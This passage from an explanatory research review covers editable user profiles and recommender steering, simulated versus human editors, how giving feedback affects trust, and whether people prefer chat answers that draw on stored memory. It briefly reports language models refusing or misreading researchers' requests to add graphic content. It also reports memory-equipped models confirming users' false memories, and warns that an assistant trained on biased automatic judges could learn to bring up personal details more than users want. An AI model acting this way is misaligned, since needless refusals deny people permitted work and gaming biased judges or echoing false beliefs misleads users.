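Selecting pairs on which the two models disagreed would not by itself favor the corrected model, since two equally accurate models would each be right about half the time. Selecting confident predictions could make the corrected model look more accurate than it was, if it was more often the confident one and confident predictions were right more often. Participants also saw the prediction before judging it, which may have influenced their judgments. Asking them to choose first would have avoided this.

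Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The method needs a collection of options from a single domain, and they did not test whether dimensions found in one domain work in another. The language model that names the dimensions may pass on its biases. They tried the method on wines and chatbot answers, but without participants. The best settings differed between dilemmas and films, so a developer would need a pilot study of about 50 people for each new domain. Participants did not judge summaries made with the better settings, so nobody knows whether they would have liked those more or less.

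### Whether an edit changes the recommendations

In this experiment, the corrections changed the weights directly. In most profile systems, the user edits a text, and a separate model has to act on it. To test whether their recommender acted on such edits, Ramos and colleagues chose 200 users whose profiles didn't mention a certain feature, such as comedy. A language model rewrote each profile to say that the user liked it. The recommender then ranked 100 items with the feature and 100 without. The share of top-ten items with the feature rose for every feature they tested, for both films and hotels.

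They did not get the same control over dislikes. The average rating in their data was 4 out of 5, so nearly all the profiles contained only likes, and the predictor had few dislikes to learn from.

Mamie and van den Bergh got a less encouraging result with the same design. They rewrote a romantic comedy fan's profile to describe a fan of crime thrillers, then predicted ratings for 110 films from each of three genres. Predicted ratings rose by 0.09 stars for crime films but also by 0.06 for romances, and the share of crime films in the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%.

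They also changed the predictor's internal representation of the profile directly. Before the change, a simple classifier that read this representation gave a 6% probability that the person preferred crime to romance. Afterward it gave 100%, but the predicted ratings of crime films fell slightly, so the predictor was not using the preference encoded there to rank films.

Ramos and colleagues used many real profiles and the features that reviewers mentioned, while the reproduction used one invented profile and genres taken from film descriptions. Small changes in ratings can reorder a top ten when many items have nearly the same score. The original test therefore shows that an edit can have some effect, but not that the effect is large enough for a user to notice.

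### More and less of 94 kinds of content

Zhou and colleagues built SteerEval to test requests that go beyond genre. Its tags are 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as whether a dog dies. For each tag, the test adds a sentence to the profiles of ten MovieLens users, asking for more or less of it. The recommender ranks 50 films with the tag and 50 without, before and after the edit. The score is the chance that a film with the tag ranks above one without it.

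When the edit asked for more, this chance rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points, and it rose for 89 of the 94 tags. When the edit asked for less, the chance fell by an average of 2.7 points, and it fell for 76 tags. These averages are statistically significant, but the calculation treated all 940 cases as independent although they involved the same ten users, so it is unclear how well the result applies to other people.

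Those figures come from a recommender in which a language model scored each film. A faster design, which compared the embeddings of the profile and the film, raised rankings when users asked for less of something. If Nadia wrote that she did not want horror, it would tend to rank horror films higher because her profile now contained the word "horror".

Asking for less of a genre lowered the score by 6.5 points on average, while asking to avoid a content warning lowered it by only 1.7. For "the dog dies", the score changed by only 0.1 points, so a viewer who asked to avoid such films would see almost the same list as before.

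Much of the problem was that the recommender did not know what happened in the films. When Zhou and colleagues added that information to the film descriptions, the effect of asking to avoid a content warning grew from 1.7 to 17.2 points. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably know more about the films. Even a 17-point effect would leave many unwanted films on the list, so a filter would work better for someone who needs to avoid a subject completely.

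The language model also refused or badly misread many requests, especially when asked to rewrite a profile to include more graphic content. The researchers removed 53 further content warnings for this reason, so the averages leave out some of the hardest cases.

Edits can also damage the rest of a profile. The test included the next film each person watched. When a profile was edited to favor a tag that this film had, the film's average position among the 50 films with that tag worsened from about 21 to 24.5. A random order would average about 25, so the profile had lost most of its ability to pick out the right film. In the other cases, the position changed by about one place or less. The test is somewhat biased against the edited profile, because the person chose the film without having requested the change.

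Guo and colleagues tested edits by real users on Instagram. They measured the share of a person's newly added interests that led to at least one matching video later that day. In a randomised experiment, they removed parts of the system one after another. Removing the ranking boost for new interests lowered this share by 8.7 percentage points. Removing the reserved places near the top lowered it by a further 11.1 points, and removing the dedicated search for matching videos by another 13.7. Meta therefore needed several mechanisms to make edits take effect. The study's measure doesn't capture whether people enjoyed the videos.

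### Simulated editors and real ones

Apart from the Instagram study, these tests of edited profiles used edits by researchers, templates or language models. Such edits can test whether a recommender responds to a clear instruction, but they cannot show what people would write or whether they would like the results.

Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared simulated editors with real ones in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. Their system summarised Wikipedia articles, and an editor revised each summary for an audience such as children or busy managers. One version of the system inferred the editor's style from the revisions and kept a written list of preferences, another used the last five revisions as examples, and a third did not personalise. If personalisation worked, later summaries would need fewer changes.

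When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, simulated the editor, both kinds of personalisation did better than the plain version after a single article. With 30 human editors, the examples brought no significant improvement. Summaries based on the written list needed fewer changes over time, but only eight people used that version, and all of them seemed to just cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou concluded that personalisation had not helped the human editors, contrary to the simulation's results.

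The simulated editors were easier to learn from than people because their style was more extreme and more consistent. They also wrote more: their revised summaries for the children's audience averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people. Without a separate step to check whether a summary needed changes, GPT-4o rewrote summaries that were already suitable.

Before revising each summary, people also rated how suitable it was. Their ratings correlated at only 0.37 with how little they changed, so the amount of editing accounts for about 14% of the variation in ratings. Someone may leave a text alone because it is good or because they are tired. Measuring satisfaction by a simulated editor's changes is therefore a problem both because the simulated editor behaves differently from a person and because editing is a weak sign of what a person thinks.

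The results from human participants are uncertain too. Of the 64 people who finished, Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. The second rule could have removed people who were happy with the summary, although the researchers report similar conclusions with looser rules.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found a similar gap with much simpler simulated participants, which had fixed preferences and made occasional random mistakes. At the settings used in the live experiment, category selection on dilemmas improved accuracy by 5.7 percentage points for simulated participants and 1.1 for real ones. The simulated corrections reported a true preference with some noise, but real people's corrections may not.

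### How giving feedback affects later ratings

Correcting a system can also change how accurate people think it is. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photos in three rounds, with boxes marking where a system had supposedly found faces. Some participants corrected the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections. The others only marked each result as right or wrong.

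The researchers had prepared all the results in advance, and everyone saw 18 errors. Depending on the group, the error rate fell, rose or stayed the same over time. People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, whether or not it seemed to improve. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error takes effort and makes the error easier to remember.

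In the first study, only the people who made corrections believed that the system was learning, so the effects of correction and belief could not be separated. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated them in an experiment with 107 people. Believing that the system was learning made no clear difference. Compared with people who didn't correct boxes, those who did thought the system had got worse over time. The abstract reports that estimated accuracy and trust both fell, but neither difference was significant. The experiment reused data from the first study for two of its four groups, so it was not an independent replication.

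In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a system classified passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that mattered most. Some participants corrected the classification, some also chose better words, and others gave no feedback that they thought the system would use. The kind of feedback did not significantly affect participants' trust or their estimates of the system's accuracy. Those estimates rose in all groups over the three rounds, although actual accuracy stayed at 80%.

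Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differ because the location of a face is a fact, while the importance of a word is partly a matter of opinion. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in material and length, and none varied subjectivity alone. The rise in the text experiments also occurred in people who gave no feedback, so feedback in particular cannot explain it. Participants may have got used to how the system worked.

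User profiles contain both kinds of statement. Correcting the city where Nadia lives is like moving a box to the right face, while changing "love" to "like" is closer to choosing the most important words. If these results carry over, the first kind of correction might make her trust the rest of the profile less, while the second might not. Time spent with the profile could also raise her rating, so if she gives it 4 before editing and 6 afterwards, the two-point rise does not measure how much the text improved.

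The study by Wojtowicz and colleagues partly avoids this problem. Each participant judged both models after making the same corrections, so a general rise or fall in trust would affect both and largely cancel out. The comparison still favors the summary that contains the person's own corrections.

Developers can check for these effects by asking users to rate individual statements before and after editing, including the statements they didn't change. If Nadia changes her rating of an unedited statement, the cause must be something other than its wording. A second group that rereads the profile without editing it would show how much of the change comes from familiarity.

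To test accuracy, developers can compare how well the old and new profiles predict Nadia's choices after the edit. They should not use the new profile to select the films she sees during this test. If she asked for more documentaries and the service then offered her little else, she would watch more of them, and her edit would look like a good prediction.

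## Whether people prefer answers that draw on their memory

Chat assistants store facts about users to write better answers, so one test of memory is whether users prefer answers that use it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on facts about them and the other did not. Overall, the participants did not clearly prefer either kind, but automatic judges favoured the answers with memory far more often than the participants did.

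### How the researchers made the pairs

Participants pasted a long prompt into their own ChatGPT accounts to get a description of themselves, written as short memory entries based on their past chats and saved memory, and a list of their recent questions. They could edit the result, and they added events from the past month. The study used this profile in place of ChatGPT's own memory system.

For each question, a program retrieved nine related entries by comparing embeddings, even if few of them were useful. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. An entry about the Spider-Man trilogy showed what "them" meant, but the other eight included ones about a smokehouse dinner and a habit of looking out for promotions.

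GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5, chosen at random, then wrote one answer with the nine entries and one without. For the answer with memory, the model got one of three instructions:

- **Conservative:** use an entry only if it would meaningfully improve this answer.
- **Ordinary:** include relevant entries naturally, and personalise the examples even in factual answers if that helps.
- **Aggressive:** always look for connections to the user's life, and mention relevant entries explicitly.

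Because many such pairs would differ very little, a language model screened the candidates, and the researchers kept the 15 pairs per person in which memory had made the largest difference. They describe 100 candidates per person, although the prompt they reproduce specifies only 30 questions. Because of the screening, the results apply to questions where memory changes the answer a lot and may not hold for everyday questions.

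Participants saw the two answers labelled A and B and compared them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The labels did not reveal which answer used memory, but participants could work it out if an answer mentioned someone's habits, so the comparison was not fully blind. After removing incomplete and careless work, the researchers had 821 judgements.

### What people preferred

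| Condition | Preferred with memory | Preferred without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative instructions | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive instructions | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

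The paper does not report the number of judgements for each instruction. If each instruction had a third of the 821 judgements, the gap under ordinary instructions would be about nine judgements, which could easily be chance. The gap under aggressive instructions would be about 40, which is much harder to explain by chance. But each person made about nine of the 821 judgements, so the evidence is weaker than if 821 people had made one each.

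The answering model seems to have mattered more than the instructions. People mostly preferred Gemini's answers without memory, but GPT's and Claude's with it. The rows for the three models cannot cover exactly the same judgements as the overall row for ordinary instructions. If they did, Gemini would have to have written at least 40% of the pairs for the overall share preferring memory to be as low as 38.7%. The share preferring no memory would then be at least 44.8%, not 41.9%. The researchers do not explain the mismatch.

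Even a relevant profile entry did not always help. One participant asked when to set aside time to finish a presentation. The answer with memory suggested noon to 2 p.m. because, according to the profile, the participant was most productive around noon. The participant rated the other answer much better but gave no reason. That answer was longer, had more headings and also covered the evening and the next morning.

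A larger trial by Google DeepMind also found that people noticed personalisation without valuing the answers more. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Those whose chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions found it clearly more personalised than people whose chatbot remembered nothing, but they did not rate it as more useful, competent or appropriate.

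### Automatic judges

Developers often use models to grade answers because human ratings are slow and expensive. The memory study tested such judges on the 291 pairs for which participants had called one answer "much better":

| Judge | Chose the answer with memory | Agreed with the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 58.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, shown the memory entries | 81.1% | 52.9% |
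| Skywork-Reward-V2, not shown the entries | 19.6% | 58.8% |

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a reward model, trained to score answers as people would. Its choices depended heavily on whether it was given the entries, but they didn't match the participants' choices much either way. Always choosing the answer without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time. GPT-5.2's confidence averaged 76.6 out of 100 when it was right and 73.8 when it was wrong, so it was little help in finding the model's mistakes.

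One possible reason is that language models often fail to ignore stored preferences that don't apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduced RPEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can judge if a preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. A taste for music with a strong rhythm, for example, should be ignored when someone wants audio to fall asleep to. When the preference should have been ignored, human annotators chose correctly 86% of the time, and four language models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. GPT-5 scored 12%, although the models were instructed to consider whether each preference applied.

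An assistant trained to please judges with this bias could learn to bring up personal details more often than users want.

### A model that predicts the preference

The researchers then built their own predictor. A language model read small batches of answer pairs, with the participants' choices, and proposed criteria that might explain those choices. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 12 features. Most compare the two answers, for example by length, while others describe the question or both answers together.

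As in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a weighted sum of the features gives the probability p that the person prefers the answer with memory:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂))

Each x is a feature's value, measured in standard deviations from its average, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. These were the five largest weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| The answer with memory has more headings than the other | +0.646 |
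| The answer with memory is longer than the other | +0.571 |
| The nine entries are relevant to the question | +0.386 |
| The entries justify what the answer with memory assumes about the person | +0.323 |
| The answer with memory assumes more about the person than the question establishes | −0.201 |

Formatting and length can outweigh irrelevant memory in the model. Suppose Nadia's nine entries are one standard deviation less relevant than average, every other feature is average and b is 0. The sum is −0.386, which gives the answer with memory a 40% chance of being preferred. If that answer also scores one standard deviation above average for both extra headings and extra length, the sum rises to 0.831 and the chance to 70%.

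The researchers trained the model on some participants and tested it on others. It predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly. It scored 62.5% with only the three memory features and 67.0% with only the other nine. The weights are the same for everyone, so the model has learned people's general preferences rather than Nadia's own.

Some of the learned model's success may come from recognising which assistant wrote the pair. Among the strong preferences, people chose the answer without memory in 70.6% of Gemini's pairs and the answer with memory in 75.6% of Claude's. The published figures imply that a rule using only the assistant's name would have been right about 64% of the time, more often than any of the automatic judges. The learned model's advantage over this rule was largest on GPT's pairs, where the model scored 66.0% and the rule would have scored 51.8%.

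Because the length of an answer affects how people rate it, it is also harder to tell what they think of memory itself. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four models without knowing which was which. One model's prompt contained either the person's demographic details or those details with a written user profile. People picked its first answer 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for a generic model. But its answers were also shorter, averaging 262 characters compared with 306. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference was no longer significant. A fairer test of memory would compare answers of the same length and layout.

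The profiles may not have caused the problem in that experiment. Models given a profile averaged 59 out of 100, about the same as the generic model, while those given only demographic details averaged 52.

### How noise limits accuracy

Ten of the participants in the memory study judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when their first preference had been strong (73.9%) than when it had been slight (58.6%), so the researchers tested their model only on strong preferences.

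This inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be, as it does with the survey answers that Ahn and colleagues studied. Researchers who study recommender systems call this limit the "magic barrier". *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) explains that it can be impossible to tell which of two very good systems is better, because the difference between them is smaller than the noise in people's ratings.

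The researchers describe their 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people agree with themselves. A model could score higher than 73.9%, because self-agreement compares two noisy judgements, while a model's score involves only one. Suppose people pick their real favourite of two answers 80% of the time in each session. They will pick the favourite both times in 64% of cases and the other answer both times in 4%, so they will agree with themselves 68% of the time. A model that always predicted the favourite would score 80%.

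If every comparison is equally noisy, the limit is:

highest possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × √(2 × agreement − 1)

For an agreement of 73.9%, this gives 84.6%.

The limit is lower if some comparisons are noisier than others. In the extreme case, people would be certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and the limit would be 73.9%. The model has therefore covered between 60% and 94% of the distance from the 55.0% baseline to the limit. The real range is wider, because the 73.9% comes from only 46 comparisons and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%.

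Retests are also useful for other kinds of predictions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave 1,052 Americans the same survey twice, two weeks apart. People repeated 79.5% of their answers. A language model given a long interview with each person and their answers to other survey questions matched 72.8% of the original answers. Always guessing the most common answer matched 59.3%. Because of the retest, the model's score can be compared with 79.5% rather than 100%.

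### Accurate memory and welcome memory

The memory study compares answers with and without memory, but it does not test whether the memory's accuracy affects preferences. Participants could correct their profiles, but the researchers report no ratings of how accurate the entries were. Someone who rejected an answer with memory may have done so because an entry was false, because it was true but irrelevant, or because it was true and relevant but used in a way that made the answer too narrow.

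Researchers could separate these reasons by adding two more answers to each question, one written from the person's profile with a false entry inserted and one written from a decoy profile. If people liked the answers from their own correct profile no better than these, the memory's accuracy would matter little to their preferences.

Another benchmark shows that memory can harm an answer even when the stored facts are correct. For *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,700 test questions, including some unrelated to the user's interests. On those, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding unnecessary personal details, as expected of a model that had none to bring up. With memory, it scored between 38 and 78, depending on the memory system, because it often used facts that it should have left out. Hu and colleagues also found that the memory systems retrieved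 entries even for unrelated questions, much as the program in the preference study always retrieved nine entries.

In 200 other questions, the user asked about a false memory, and the model had to avoid confirming it. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without memory and 22 to 27 with memory. These questions come closer to testing inaccurate memory, but the mistake was in the question rather than in what the system had stored. A language model graded the answers, so the scores do not measure how much users would mind such errors.

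*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) collected ratings from forty people who talked to an AI diary companion for four months. The amount of memory the companion could use varied at random between sessions. Its accuracy on direct questions about past conversations ranged from 19.7% to 70.1%, but users' satisfaction hardly changed. Even the version with the least memory had a summary of earlier conversations, so the result does not show that an assistant could do without memory.

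Memory seemed to matter more when users themselves referred to an earlier conversation. In 48 such sessions, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher when a model could use the same context to write a reply that showed memory of that conversation.

Sumida and colleagues also examined 70 moments when the companion brought up the past unprompted. Satisfaction had no clear relation to whether earlier conversations supported what the companion said, but only three of the 70 statements had no support, so the study had little chance of detecting harm from false memories. Timing may matter more. In the eight rated sessions where the companion brought up the past at a bad moment, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's average, though eight sessions are too few to be sure.
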